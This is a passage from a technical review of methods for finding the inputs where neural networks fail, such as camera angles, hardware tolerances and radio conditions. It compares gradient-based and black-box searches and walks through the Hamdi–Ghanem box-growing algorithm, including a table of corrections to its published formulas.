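Roy and colleagues scored each method by dividing the highest error it found by the highest error any method found. For the box-trained models, averaged over seeds, the worst of 1,000 random devices scored 0.42 to 0.71. CMA-ES scored 0.73 to 0.90 after 1,200 evaluations and was still improving. On three of the four tasks, a single gradient run from near the centre scored 0.97 to 1.00 using 31 evaluations, 30 of them with a backward pass. Even at the highest overhead that Dawson and colleagues measured, this run would be equivalent to no more than about 140 plain evaluations.

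More random samples did little to close the gap. In the 24 models that Roy and colleagues tested with 16,256 random devices, the error found by the search was still 1.21 to 2.26 times as large as the worst random one. For four models they increased the sample to 100,000 random devices, and the worst error among these was 0.47 to 0.68 times the one found by the search.

They explain this with the same idealised case, in which the parameters contribute independently and equally. Let each of D parameters vary evenly between −1 and 1, and add up to g to the error. The worst device is then Dg above the average. The standard deviation of the error is g√(D/3), and the worst of N random devices is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. Dividing the first excess by the second gives

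√(3D / (2 ln N)).

For 32 parameters and 1,000 samples, the formula gives a ratio of 2.64, so the worst device is 2.64 times as far above the average as the worst random one. With 100,000 samples, the ratio is still 2.04. Roy and colleagues offer the formula only as intuition, and several of the ratios they observed were higher. It correctly predicts that random sampling does better with fewer parameters. When they forced all four layers to share the same eight parameters, the error found by search was only 1.07 to 1.44 times that of the worst of 200 random devices. However, sharing parameters also changed which devices were allowed, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

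### Where gradient ascent did not win

On the fourth task, which predicts the flow in a cavity with a moving lid, no method was always best. The gradient run from near the centre found the worst device for only 4 of the 25 box-trained models. For 17 others, the worst device came from a gradient run started from the best result of another method. Gradient ascent was mainly useful on this task for improving starting points that a black-box search had found, much as in the steam condenser.

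Coordinate ascent found the worst device in 13 of the 20 models trained without the tolerance box. In the other seven, gradient ascent found it after starting from the best device of coordinate ascent or differential evolution. Corners seem to be a good place to search in these models, since random corners alone, with the full budget of 16,256 evaluations, came within 3% of the error found by search in all four models tested.

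Models trained on a box of inputs often fail away from its corners. In several that the researchers examined, the worst device had the sharpest pixels and lowest contrast that the tolerances allow, but almost no misalignment. A search restricted to corners can't reach such a device because every corner sets misalignment to one of its extremes. For most of the heat-exchanger models tested, searching found an error 1.5 to 1.9 times the worst found by trying random corners with the same budget.

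The choice of f also affects what a search finds. The heat-exchanger search maximised the error over the whole predicted flow, but an engineer might care only about the average pressure. In 6 of 30 models, the device with the largest overall error had a smaller pressure error than the worst of 1,000 random devices. Roy and colleagues then searched directly for errors in the average pressure and in the flow speed, adding nine models with more detailed optics. For both quantities in all 39 models, the search found a device with a larger error than any of the 1,000 random devices. Gradient ascent found the worst device in 49 of these 78 searches and coordinate ascent in 29.

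Some results of the main search also depended on its random fabrication errors, which were drawn once and held fixed. The researchers later kept the 32 parameters it had found, redrew the fabrication errors 20 times and added measurement noise. In 116 of the 120 models, the average error was still at least as high as the worst of 200 random devices. In the other four, it fell below that level, in one case to 0.67 times as high. All four were cavity models given extra training on devices found by gradient ascent. In these models, the random fabrication errors mattered about as much as the parameters the search had tuned.

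Each search in the study returns a single device rather than a region, and the researchers did not measure how far the 32 parameters can move before the device's error drops. Redrawing the fabrication errors is a useful check, but it doesn't vary those parameters. The highest error found is only a lower bound on the worst case. Roy and colleagues tried to prove an upper bound for two models, but over the full tolerance box the bound was at least 600 million times the highest error they had found.

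The result also doesn't show that a black-box search would find a much worse device. Taking the same 30 steps with central differences would require about 1,950 evaluations, fewer than a single run of differential evolution. Roy and colleagues did not try this, but their main simulator has no measurement noise, so the estimated slopes should be close to the exact ones. If so, backpropagation mainly saves time here, and the gradient run would find much the same device without it.

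### A small advantage with three inputs

Gradients should matter less when there are few inputs, and a test of radio receivers is consistent with this. Belgiovine, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, looked for conditions in which a neural network decodes radio signals worse than a conventional receiver. They measured this as the neural receiver's error rate minus the conventional one's. They varied the speed of the user's device, the noise level and the delay spread, which measures how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive. They ran 100 searches from random starting points, each with up to 100 gradient steps, and ended a search when it found a failure or stopped making progress.

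On Belgiovine and colleagues' largest receiver, the gradient search took 2,511 tests to find 42 confirmed failures, or 59.8 tests per failure. A grid of 10,000 points found 135 failures, or 74.1 tests per failure, so the gradient search needed 19% fewer tests per failure. But they count each gradient step as one test, although it also involves a backward pass. If that pass makes a step more than 24% slower, the gradient search loses its advantage in computing time, and most of the overheads that Dawson and colleagues measured were larger than that. The grid also covers the space evenly, so it shows where failures are common as well as where they occur.

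Memory limits allowed only 25 simulated signals per step, so the error rates were noisy. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,500 signals, only 34 of the 51 searches that had ended in a failure still met the original criterion of about 10% more errors than the conventional receiver. The figure of 42 uses a looser criterion, which counts any case where the neural receiver does no better than the conventional one. A tester should therefore rerun a starting point before growing a box from it.

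Belgiovine and colleagues expect a much larger advantage with more inputs. The computation needed for a grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while they estimate that the computation for their search grows only in proportion to it. This comparison comes from formulas, not experiments, and doesn't show that the same number of restarts would still find the failures. The results of Roy and colleagues are better evidence that gradients help in high dimensions.

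### Sampling a population of failures

Gradient ascent tends to return the most extreme input near each start, and several starts may lead to the same one. To see the range of possible failures, a tester can sample from them instead. Dawson and colleagues do this in RADIUM, where they search for scenarios that make a robot or other automated system fail, and also adjust the system to avoid those failures.

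They give each scenario u a weight

p(u) ∝ p₀(u) × exp(−[J* − J(u)]₊).

Here p₀(u) is how likely the scenario is in ordinary use, J(u) measures how badly the system does, and J* is the threshold at which J counts as a failure. The bracket [x]₊ is a smoothed version of max(x, 0). Without the smoothing, a failure keeps its full ordinary probability, while a scenario with J 2 below the threshold keeps only e^−2, or 14%, of its ordinary probability. The sample therefore favours failures that are likely to occur over extreme but far-fetched ones.

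Random-walk Metropolis, a standard sampling method from statistics, needs only the model's outputs. It proposes a new scenario u′ by adding random noise to the current scenario u. If p(u′) is higher than p(u), it moves to u′. Otherwise, it moves with probability p(u′)/p(u). Over many steps, it visits scenarios in proportion to their weights.

The gradient version, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, shifts each proposal uphill:

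u′ = u + ε ∇log p(u) + noise.

The noise has variance 2ε in each input. The acceptance rule needs a correction because the sampler is now more likely to propose a step uphill than the step back. If the gradient is zero, the shift and the correction vanish, leaving random-walk Metropolis. Comparing this sampler with random-walk Metropolis therefore isolates the effect of the gradient better than, for example, comparing gradient ascent with CMA-ES.

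The shift matters more as the number of inputs grows. With one input, half of all random steps go straight uphill, but with 100 inputs, a random step typically goes mostly sideways, with only about a tenth of its length along the gradient. Dawson and colleagues prove that the number of steps the gradient version needs grows at most roughly with the square of the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the cost function is smooth and that the ordinary probability dominates far from the centre. They acknowledge that smoothness is hard to verify and fails when rigid objects collide. They don't prove a corresponding rate for the version without gradients.

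Either version can get stuck around one type of failure. To prevent this, Dawson and colleagues multiply the exponent by a factor that rises from 0 to nearly 1 during the search. The sampler starts by drawing ordinary scenarios and moves gradually towards failures, which gives different parts of the population time to settle on different failures.

They tested both versions in 12 simulated environments, including drone formations, power grids and self-driving cars. In the best cases, the version with gradients reached solutions with 10 times lower cost and needed half as many iterations. These figures measure the repaired systems, not the failures found. The gradient version uses gradients both to find failures and to repair the system, and in some tasks the repair adjusts more than 200,000 network weights while the failure search varies only four inputs. Much of the improvement could therefore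 come from better repairs.

The advantage was clearest in tasks without cameras. In tasks with cameras, gradients improved the results only in some cases, possibly because objects that block each other from view make the gradients unreliable. In the driving and drone tasks with cameras, computing the gradient also made each simulation take 2.5 to 4.7 times as long, so a search with half as many iterations would still take longer.

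At least some of the failures were real. The researchers reproduced a predicted crash with a one-tenth-scale model car. In 20 random trials, the original controller failed five times and the repaired one once, though that is a small sample.

The populations in these experiments contained only 5 or 10 scenarios each. That is enough to give a tester several places to start growing a box, but fitting a region over 20 or more inputs directly to the sampled failures would take many more scenarios.

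## Growing a box from a starting point

Hamdi and Ghanem grow a region by putting a tiny box around a starting point and pushing its sides outwards in small steps. With a single input, each step needs only the scores at the two ends of the box or just outside them. With n inputs, the box has 2n sides, and the best move for each side depends on the scores across that whole side. The algorithm estimates these scores from the corners alone, which keeps the formulas simple but means that each step takes a lot of computation and the algorithm misses some failures.

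Each side moves separately, so the box can grow long in one direction and stay short in another. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) illustrates the benefit with a small two-input network. If the box must allow both inputs to vary by the same amount, the nearest decision boundary limits the whole box, even when there is room to grow in other directions.

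### The algorithm in n dimensions

Moving the upper bound of input k out by a tiny amount h adds a thin slab to the box, so the integral of f grows by h times the integral of f over the face that moved. This is the Leibniz rule again, with a whole face in place of a single endpoint.

Nobody can compute that integral exactly when f is a neural network, so Hamdi and Ghanem use the trapezoid rule, which replaces a curve with a straight line between its ends:

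∫ f(u) du ≈ (b − a) × (f(a) + f(b)) / 2.

In several dimensions, the rule estimates an integral as the volume times the average score at the corners. A box in n dimensions has 2^n corners, because each input can be at its lower or upper bound, and each side of the box contains half of the corners.

For a given input k, let r be the width of the box in that dimension and F the area of a side perpendicular to that dimension, i.e. the product of the other widths. Let m⁺ be the average score at the corners on the upper side and m⁻ the average at the corners on the lower side. Raising the upper bound then changes the integral by about F m⁺ per unit, and raising the lower bound changes it by about −F m⁻ per unit.

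The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set the bounds of each input to u − ε and u + ε, where u is its value at the starting point and ε is small.
2. Evaluate f at all 2^n corners. The black-box outer-inner version also evaluates f at the corners of the slightly larger outer box. The white-box version instead computes the gradient at each corner of the inner box.
3. For every input, average the scores on the two opposite sides and work out the slope of the objective with respect to both bounds.
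4. Move all 2n bounds at once, each by η times its slope, in the direction that improves the objective.
5. Recompute the widths and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

There is no stopping test, so the result is whatever box exists after the last round. For the size-penalised objective, the upper bound moves by

η (F m⁺ − λr),

and the lower bound moves the other way by the same formula with m⁻. For the black-box outer-inner objective, the upper bound moves by

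η F [2m⁺ − (1 + α)^(n−1) × ((1 + α/2) M⁺ + (α/2) M⁻)],

where M⁺ and M⁻ are the averages over the corners of the outer box. The factor (1 + α)^(n−1) is there because the outer box has larger sides.

### One step by hand

Take a box from 120 to 150 degrees of azimuth and from 10 to 40 degrees of elevation, with these made-up scores at its corners:

| | Azimuth 120 | Azimuth 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
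| Elevation 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The average score on the side at azimuth 150 is 0.4, and the side is 30 degrees long, so the estimated integral along it is 12. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 30 = 3, and with η = 0.1 the bound moves out by 0.1 × (12 − 3) = 0.9 degrees, to 150.9. The same calculation moves the lower azimuth bound from 120 to 117.75, the upper elevation bound from 40 to 41.2, and the lower elevation bound from 10 to 8.05, so the box grows fastest towards the higher scores.

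For the black-box outer-inner version with α = 0.05, the outer box extends 0.75 degrees further on every side. Suppose the scores at its corners average 0.37 on the high-azimuth side and 0.85 on the low-azimuth side. The upper azimuth bound then moves by

0.1 × 30 × [0.8 − 1.05 × (1.025 × 0.37 + 0.025 × 0.85)] = 1.14 degrees.

The plain integral, with no penalty and no shell, would move it by 1.2 degrees, so the shell makes little difference here.

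### What changes as inputs are added

The area F causes trouble in higher dimensions because it multiplies every step. With eight inputs and a score of 1 everywhere, a box 0.2 wide in every dimension has an F of 0.2^7, or about 0.000013, and hardly grows in 800 steps. If the box is 10 wide, F is 10 million, and with η = 0.1 the first step moves each bound by about a million units, so no single step size suits both boxes. Dividing each slope by F solves this, because each bound then moves by η times an average score, as it does in one dimension. Hamdi and Ghanem tested only one and two inputs, where the problem is mild.

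The size penalty also stops working as intended in more than one dimension. In one dimension, it caps the width at 1/λ. In two dimensions, a square box of width r on a plateau with score 1 has a slope of r − λr, which is positive at any width if λ is below 1. The box keeps growing until the average score at the corners of a side falls to λ, which is 0.1. In three dimensions, a cube on the same plateau shrinks if it is narrower than 0.1 and grows if it is wider. But Hamdi and Ghanem report that this objective usually gave the smallest boxes in two dimensions, so their code may scale the penalty differently from their formula.

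The black-box outer-inner objective has the opposite problem. On a plateau, its bounds move out only if the shell has a smaller volume than the box, which means (1 + α)^n < 2. At α = 0.05, this holds for up to 14 inputs. With 15 or more, even a box in the middle of a perfect plateau shrinks unless the tester makes the shell thinner.

### The white-box version: a shell with no thickness

The outer-inner objective is the shell's integral minus q times the box's integral. The black-box version sets q to 1. The white-box version sets q to α/β, where β is the gradient weight, and then makes the shell infinitely thin.

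Multiplying the objective by β/α doesn't move its minimum, so in one dimension the quantity to minimise is

L = (β/α) × (integral over the shell) − (integral over the box).

The shell runs from A to a and from b to B. Moving b outwards by 1 moves B by 1 + α/2 and A by −α/2, so by the Leibniz rule

∂L/∂b = (β/α) × [(1 + α/2) f(B) + (α/2) f(A) − f(b)] − f(b).

Collecting the terms that are still divided by α gives

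∂L/∂b = β × (f(B) − f(b))/α + (β/2) × (f(A) + f(B)) − f(b).

As α shrinks to zero, A and B approach a and b. The distance from b to B is α(b − a)/2, so f(B) − f(b) approaches that distance times the slope f′(b). The α cancels, and what remains is

∂L/∂b = (β/2)(b − a) f′(b) + (β/2)(f(a) + f(b)) − f(b).

The same steps for the lower bound give

∂L/∂a = (β/2)(b − a) f′(a) − (β/2)(f(a) + f(b)) + f(a).

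The search subtracts η times these slopes from the bounds. It needs the score and the gradient at each end, but it no longer uses α or evaluates an outer box.

A shortcut to the same result makes the objective easier to understand. A very thin shell consists of two strips, each α(b − a)/2 wide, with heights close to f(a) and f(b). Their total area is therefore α times T, where T = (b − a)(f(a) + f(b))/2 is the trapezoid estimate of the integral over the box. If I is the exact integral, the objective becomes

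L = βT − I.

Minimising this favours a box with high scores inside and low scores at its ends. If β is zero, only the plain integral remains, as Hamdi and Ghanem point out.

### What the gradient does to the box

If the score is falling at the upper bound, f′(b) is negative and the gradient term pushes the bound further out. If the score is rising there, the term holds the bound back. The box therefore tends to cross a falling edge and settle at the bottom of the valley beyond it.

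This is different from stopping at a chosen score. If the scores at the two ends are equal, the upper bound stops moving when

(1 − β) f(b) = (β/2)(b − a) f′(b).

For β between 0 and 1, the left side is positive wherever the score is positive, so the score must be rising where the bound stops. The bound therefore can't stop on a falling edge at 0.9 or any other positive score. It can also stop at the bottom of a sharp valley, because the term pushes it outwards on one side of the bottom and back on the other.

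In the test profile, where the score is 1 up to 20 and falls to 0 at 30, suppose the box has reached −25 to 25. Its width is 50, the score at each end is 0.5 and the slope at the upper bound is −0.1 per degree. With the β of 0.0009 that Hamdi and Ghanem use, the gradient term is

(0.0009/2) × 50 × 0.1 = 0.00225,

while the terms that contain only scores add up to almost 0.5. The gradient makes the step less than half a percent longer. Even if the score fell by 0.5 per degree, which is a drop from 1 to 0 in two degrees, the term would be only about 0.011.

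A larger β gives the gradient much more influence. The table gives the two contributions at −25 and 25, the resulting step with η = 0.1, and how fast a score near 1 would have to rise at the bound to stop a box 40 degrees wide from growing.

| β | From the scores | From the gradient | Step (degrees) | Rise that stops the box (per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 0.4996 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 56 |
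| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.070 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.150 | 0.05 |

At β = 0.0009, the required rise of 56 per degree would take the score from 0 to 1 in less than a fiftieth of a degree. The gradient therefore has almost no effect on a plateau and can hold the box only in valleys where the score is already close to zero. At β = 0.5, if the score dips from 1 to 0.95 over half a degree and recovers over the next half, the bound gets stuck at the bottom of the dip. A larger β makes the search sensitive to small ripples in f, which may have nothing to do with the edge of the region. Hamdi and Ghanem don't explain why they chose a value as small as 0.0009.

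None of these settings gives a purer region in the test profile. When the box's edges are at −30 and 30, the trapezoid estimate T is zero and the integral I is 50, the most that any box can contain, so L is at its minimum for every positive β. The white-box version, the black-box version and the plain integral all end with the same 60-degree box, which has a mean score of 0.83.

### The gradient with several inputs

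With several inputs, the corners of the outer box lie diagonally outwards from those of the inner box. The slope for one bound therefore includes the gradient in every direction. At each corner, multiply the partial derivative for each input by the width of the box in that dimension. Give the result a plus sign if the input is at its upper bound and a minus sign if it is at its lower bound, then add up the results. Let g⁺ be the average of these sums over the corners on the upper side. Taking α to zero as before gives the slope for the upper bound of one input:

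F × [(β/2) g⁺ + (β/2) m⁻ − (1 − (n − ½)β) m⁺].

With one input, F is 1 and this is the earlier formula for ∂L/∂b.

In the teapot example, suppose the score at both corners with azimuth 150 falls by 0.04 per degree of azimuth and by 0.01 per degree of elevation. At elevation 10 the sum is −30 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.01 = −0.9, and at elevation 40 it is −30 × 0.04 − 30 × 0.01 = −1.5. The average is −1.2 because the two elevation terms cancel, as they always do when the slope along a side is the same at both ends.

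With β = 0.0009, the upper azimuth bound moves by 1.199 degrees, of which the gradient contributes 0.0016. The plain integral would move it by 1.2 degrees, so the four backward passes hardly change the step in this example.

### How large the gradient weight can be

Hamdi and Ghanem derive an upper limit on β from the factor that multiplies m⁺. If that factor became negative, a high score at a bound would pull the box inwards. Keeping it positive requires

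β < 2/(2n − 1),

which is 2 for one input, 0.67 for two and 0.13 for eight.

This limit isn't quite strict enough, because m⁻ also pulls the upper bound inwards. On a plateau with score c, the gradient is zero, m⁺ and m⁻ both equal c, and the slope for the upper bound is −Fc(1 − nβ). The box grows only if

β < 1/n,

which is 1 for one input, 0.5 for two and 0.125 for eight. With two inputs and β = 0.6, for example, the search satisfies the first limit, but the box shrinks on a perfect plateau. Neither limit matters at 0.0009.

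### Errors in the printed formulas

Several formulas in the paper contain mistakes, mostly wrong signs, that anyone implementing the method needs to correct. Hamdi and Ghanem apologise in their supplement for typos in the main paper.

| Formula | Printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Size penalty in n dimensions, slope for the lower bound | + λr | − λr |
| Size penalty in n dimensions, slope for the upper bound | − λr | + λr |
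| White-box slope for the lower bound, one input | + (β/2) f(b) | − (β/2) f(b) |
| White-box gradient terms from the other inputs | definitions for lower and upper bounds swapped | each bound uses the corners on its own side |
| White-box gradient terms for two inputs, final formulas | full widths | half widths |
| Upper bound of the starting box | u − ε | u + ε |
| Width | a − b | b − a |
| Last line of the derivation of the limit on β | 2/(2n − 2) | 2/(2n − 1) |

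The sign error in the penalty has the largest effect on the size-penalised version. In one dimension, Hamdi and Ghanem correctly derive a slope of −f(b) + λ(b − a) for the upper bound. The search subtracts the slope, so the penalty pulls the bound inwards. With the sign printed for n dimensions, the penalty pushes both bounds outwards. At λ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the penalty alone would widen the box by 2% per step. A wider box has a larger penalty, so the growth would never stop.

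The error in the white-box slope is easy to trace, because the line before it has the correct minus sign. The error would matter if the gradient weight β were large. On a plateau at β = 0.5, the lower bound would move out twice as fast as the upper one, although the two directions are equivalent. At β = 0.0009, the speeds differ by only about 0.1%.

The code that produced the results can't contain the errors in the starting box, at least not in this form. Both bounds would start at u − ε, so the box would have zero width and the update would divide zero by zero.

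### Differentiating the approximation instead

The updates above first differentiate the exact integral and then approximate the result. Another possibility is to approximate the integral first and differentiate the approximation. In one dimension this means maximising T, whose slope at the upper bound is

∂T/∂b = (f(a) + f(b))/2 + (b − a) f′(b)/2.

The slope of the exact integral is f(b), which doesn't involve the derivative of f. At −25 and 25 in the test profile, the exact slope is 0.5, which would make the box grow. The slope of the approximation there is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, which would make the box shrink four times as fast as the exact slope would make it grow.

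The two orders give such different answers because the trapezoid estimate depends only on the ends of the box:

| Box | Exact integral | Trapezoid estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −20 to 20 | 40 | 40 |
| −25 to 25 | 47.5 | 25 |
| −30 to 30 | 50 | 0 |

A search that maximises T ends at −20 to 20, the purest of these boxes. In this search, a falling edge holds the bound back. In the white-box outer-inner version it pushes the bound out, because that version minimises βT − I and so tries to make T small.

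Maximising T therefore uses the gradient in a way that improves purity in this profile. But the score at which the box stops depends on how steep the edge is. If the score fell by 0.01 per degree instead of 0.1, the box would grow until the score at its ends was 0.6. T also doesn't measure the interior, so the best box could stretch across a failure from one plateau to another.

Hamdi and Ghanem derive this version, with an added size penalty, in a supplement that also includes what they call "unsuccessful formulations". They don't say how this version performed. Their main algorithms keep the first order, so the trapezoid estimate is a poor way to monitor progress. In the test profile, a correct search would lower the estimate from 40 to 0 while the exact integral rises from 40 to 50.

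### What each step costs

The white-box version evaluates half as many points as the black-box outer-inner version but also needs a gradient at each of them.

| Version | Per step | 2 inputs | 8 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-penalised | 2^n scores | 4 | 256 | 1.05 million |
| Black-box outer-inner | 2^(n+1) scores | 8 | 512 | 2.1 million |
| White-box outer-inner | 2^n scores and 2^n gradients | 4 of each | 256 of each | 1.05 million of each |

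The white-box version is faster if computing a score and its gradient together takes less than twice as long as computing the score alone. It took more than twice as long in the camera-based driving and drone tasks that Dawson and colleagues timed. Those tasks are the closest to the teapot, so gradient access may make each step slower.

With two inputs, 800 steps of the black-box version take 6,400 evaluations. The full grid in the paper takes about 4,000 and shows every region, so growing a single box can take more evaluations than mapping the whole space. With eight inputs, 800 steps take about 410,000 evaluations, far fewer than the 4 × 10^16 needed for a grid with the same three-degree spacing. Hamdi and Ghanem write that their approach scales well with dimensionality, but acknowledge in the supplement that the computation still grows exponentially. With 20 inputs, 800 steps take about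 1.7 billion evaluations. With the 32 hardware parameters in the study of optical processors, the inner box alone has 4.3 billion corners.

If f is close to linear across the box, a single gradient at the centre could replace evaluating all 2^n corners. A lemma in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on proofs about neural networks, gives the highest and lowest values of a linear function on a box. They are the value at the centre plus or minus the sum, over all dimensions, of each slope's absolute value times half the box's width in that dimension. For example, if the score is 0.6 at the centre of a box 4 degrees wide in both angles, and the slopes are −0.03 and 0.01, the score at the corners ranges from 0.6 − 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.52 to 0.68. The average on each side follows from the same slopes. This works only while the box is small, because a score that stays flat and then drops sharply is not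 linear across a box that contains the drop.

### Failures that no corner touches

With one input, the bounds pass over every part of the box as it grows. If η is 0.1, the search evaluates points at most about a tenth of a degree apart, so it is unlikely to miss a wide trap. With two or more inputs, the search samples the space only at the box's corners, which trace 2^n thin paths through it.

Suppose a square box grows evenly from a starting point at (0, 0), and the score is 1 everywhere except in a circular trap of radius 5 centred on (12, 0), where it is 0. The corners move along the two diagonals, which pass about 8.5 from the centre of the trap, so no corner ever touches it. When the box is 40 by 40, the trap fills 4.9% of it, but every score the search has recorded is 1.

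The white-box version makes the same mistake. The gradient is zero at every corner it visits, with or without the trap, so the gradients at those corners can't be used to detect the trap.

How far f can depart from its corner values between two corners depends on how quickly it can change. *Improved Analysis of RANKING for Online Vertex-Weighted Bipartite Matching* (2020), a paper on an unrelated problem, includes a lemma that gives a bound for one dimension. If the slope of f never exceeds S in either direction, the trapezoid error on an interval of width w is at most Sw²/4, a quarter of the bound that Hamdi and Ghanem state. Even a fairly smooth function can fail completely between widely spaced corners. With a maximum slope of 0.1 per degree, the score can be 1 at both ends of a 20-degree interval and 0 in the middle, which gives an error of 10, half of the estimated integral.

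Including the average score inside the box doesn't necessarily help. Shou and colleagues include it in their video method, which already has a score for every 15-frame snippet. One part of their update moves a bound outwards if the score there is higher than the average inside. A failure inside the box lowers that average, so this part pushes the bound further out instead of pulling it back past the failure.

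A better remedy is to replace the corners with random points spread over each side. The average score at these points is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole side, and using 50 points on each side of a box with 20 inputs takes 2,000 evaluations per step instead of a million. The method needs no gradients, and it works best with an objective that subtracts a threshold, because the plain integral keeps increasing as the box expands across a trap, as long as the average score on the side stays positive. In the example with the circular trap, suppose the score is 0 outside the 40-by-40 square and the threshold is 0.9. With enough random points, the right side of the box would stop at about 7.4, just inside the trap's near edge, while the other three sides would continue to 20.

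## What the camera-angle experiments show about gradient access

Hamdi and Ghanem's camera-angle experiments give little support for their conclusion that gradients improve the regions their search finds. They tried all three versions of the search, and both outer-inner versions found larger regions than the size-penalised one. But only one of the outer-inner versions uses gradients, and it gives them very little weight. The experiments show more about the networks, which failed at many angles. Newer models still have some of the same weaknesses.

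### The objects, networks and settings

The test objects were 100 three-dimensional models from ShapeNet, a large public collection, with ten each of aeroplanes, bathtubs, benches, bottles, chairs, cups, pianos, rifles, vases and toilets. Hamdi and Ghanem kept each object at the centre of the image and varied the azimuth from 0 to 360 degrees and the elevation from −10 to 90 degrees. In the one-dimensional tests, they fixed the elevation at 35 degrees.

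The camera-angle experiments used AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, all trained on ImageNet. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Every search started from the same four camera positions and ran for 800 steps.

### The volume ratio

To compare the networks, Hamdi and Ghanem defined the semantic robustness volume ratio:

volume ratio = average volume of the boxes found / volume of the whole input space.

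A network that recognised every object from every angle should score 100%. The table compares the ratios with the error rates on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Top-1 error is the share of photographs where the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share where its first five guesses are all wrong.

| Network | Volume ratio | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% | 7.13% |
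| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% | 11.37% |
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% | 20.91% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% | 6.44% |

The input space covers 36,000 square degrees, so ResNet50's average box is as large as a square about 78 degrees on a side, and InceptionV3's is as large as one about 53 degrees on a side. InceptionV3 makes the fewest errors on photographs but has the smallest boxes. Hamdi and Ghanem take this as a reason to measure robustness to viewpoint separately from accuracy.

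ResNet50's lead may partly come from the choice of objects. Hamdi and Ghanem kept a shape only if ResNet50's average score for it over the space reached 0.1. This removed shapes that ResNet50 handled badly, even if another network handled them well, and kept shapes that only ResNet50 handled well. The other three networks can be compared more fairly, but their ratios are within two percentage points of each other, and the paper gives no margin of error.

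The ratio can also differ from the share of camera angles from which a network is reliable. If a network has two separate robust regions, each covering 10% of the space, and half of the searches start in each, the average box covers 10% of the space even though the network is robust over 20%. The ratio measures only size, and the outer-inner boxes tend to spread over edges where the score falls, so a network whose score fades slowly can get a higher ratio than one with an equally wide plateau and sharp edges.

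### Traps and gaps in the training data

In Hamdi and Ghanem's maps of InceptionV3, the semantic traps (low-scoring patches inside confident areas) were more apparent for complicated shapes such as chairs than for simple ones such as cups. A tester who checked a few angles on either side of a trap would have no reason to suspect it was there.

Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that more confident networks tend to have more such traps. They base this on looking at the maps of four networks, and did not count the traps or compare the counts with a measure of confidence. Their finding that traps exist is better supported, and it required only a grid, not gradients or region growing.

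Hamdi and Ghanem also averaged the maps over all four networks and the ten shapes in a class. Quirks of a single network or shape should mostly cancel out, so angles that still score low on average are a problem for all of them. The cup class has such angles, and Hamdi and Ghanem suggest that ImageNet contains few photographs of cups taken from them.

This is plausible, but besides their training data, the networks had the same test shapes and imperfect renderer in common, and some objects are hard to recognise from certain sides. Confirming the explanation would require checking the camera angles in the actual photographs. Alcorn and colleagues found a similar overlap between networks. AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that InceptionV3 confidently got wrong, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that ImageNet lacks uncommon poses, but also that the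 networks may be fragile even near familiar poses.

Hamdi and Ghanem propose using the holes to choose extra training images. Alcorn and colleagues had tried something similar when they retrained AlexNet with misclassified poses of their 30 objects. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error on seven other objects from the same categories was still 89.2%, so the network had mostly learned the particular objects rather than how to recognize objects from unusual angles.

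### Did the gradients improve the regions?

Hamdi and Ghanem write that "access to gradients enhance the quality of the detected regions" and cite their experiments, which are mainly example plots. In these plots, both outer-inner versions found larger regions than the size-penalised version. They also reached the same bounds from different starting points in the same region, such as azimuths of 120 and 140 degrees, whereas the size-penalised version stopped at different bounds.

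These are differences between objectives, since the black-box outer-inner version has both advantages without using any gradient. In their summary table, Hamdi and Ghanem use identical words to describe what the two outer-inner versions can find. They give no figures for the size, mean score or variance of the boxes from each version, so they report no measure of quality on which the gradient version does better.

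The volume ratio can't show how the three versions compare because it averages their boxes together. If the size-penalised boxes for ResNet50 had almost no volume, the two outer-inner versions would have to average about 25% of the space to produce the published 16.79%. Each could have covered about 25%, or one could have covered 10% and the other 40%.

We could learn little about gradients even from a clear difference between the two versions, because Hamdi and Ghanem set the gradient weight to 0.0009. Their upper limit for two inputs is 0.67, about 740 times as high. At this setting of 0.0009, the gradient changed each step by less than half a percent in the previous section's worked examples.

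Because the weight is so small, the white-box version is almost the same as maximising the plain integral, which Hamdi and Ghanem had rejected because its bounds can diverge. They may not have seen the bounds diverge in such short runs, since with one input a bound can move at most 80 degrees in 800 steps.

The plain integral might have done just as well in these tests, but Hamdi and Ghanem did not include it. In the one-dimensional test profile, it too gave a larger box than the size-penalised version, and reached the same box from every starting point within the region. The experiments therefore support dropping the size penalty, but they don't show that the shell around the box helped, let alone that the gradient did. The size penalty was also at a disadvantage because it capped the width at 10 degrees in one dimension.

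A better test would be to run the white-box version with and without its gradient term, from the same starting points and for the same number of steps, at β = 0.0009 and again at 0.1. This would isolate the gradient's effect on size and purity. The test would be easy to run and would not require white-box access, because central differences could estimate the gradient. With two angles, they take four evaluations per corner, so a step would take 20 evaluations in total, compared with eight for the black-box version.

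Estimated gradients may work better here than the renderer's own. Alcorn and colleagues used the same differentiable renderer in an experiment that searched for poses that would make InceptionV3 give a specific wrong answer. They chose 50 wrong answers for each object and ran 50 searches of 100 steps for each answer, starting from the best of 300 random poses. The median success rate was 92% with gradients estimated by finite differences, 78% with random search and 32% with the renderer's gradients, which they found "surprisingly noisy".

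Alcorn and colleagues warn that the 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures, which came from a different renderer with better image quality. They also searched for points, not regions. Their ordinary renderer was several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one, so rendering the 18 images for each finite-difference gradient should have taken less time than rendering one image with the differentiable renderer. The gap between 92% and 78% is good evidence that following a slope helps to find extreme points in pose space, even without access to the model's gradients.

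### Viewpoint robustness since then

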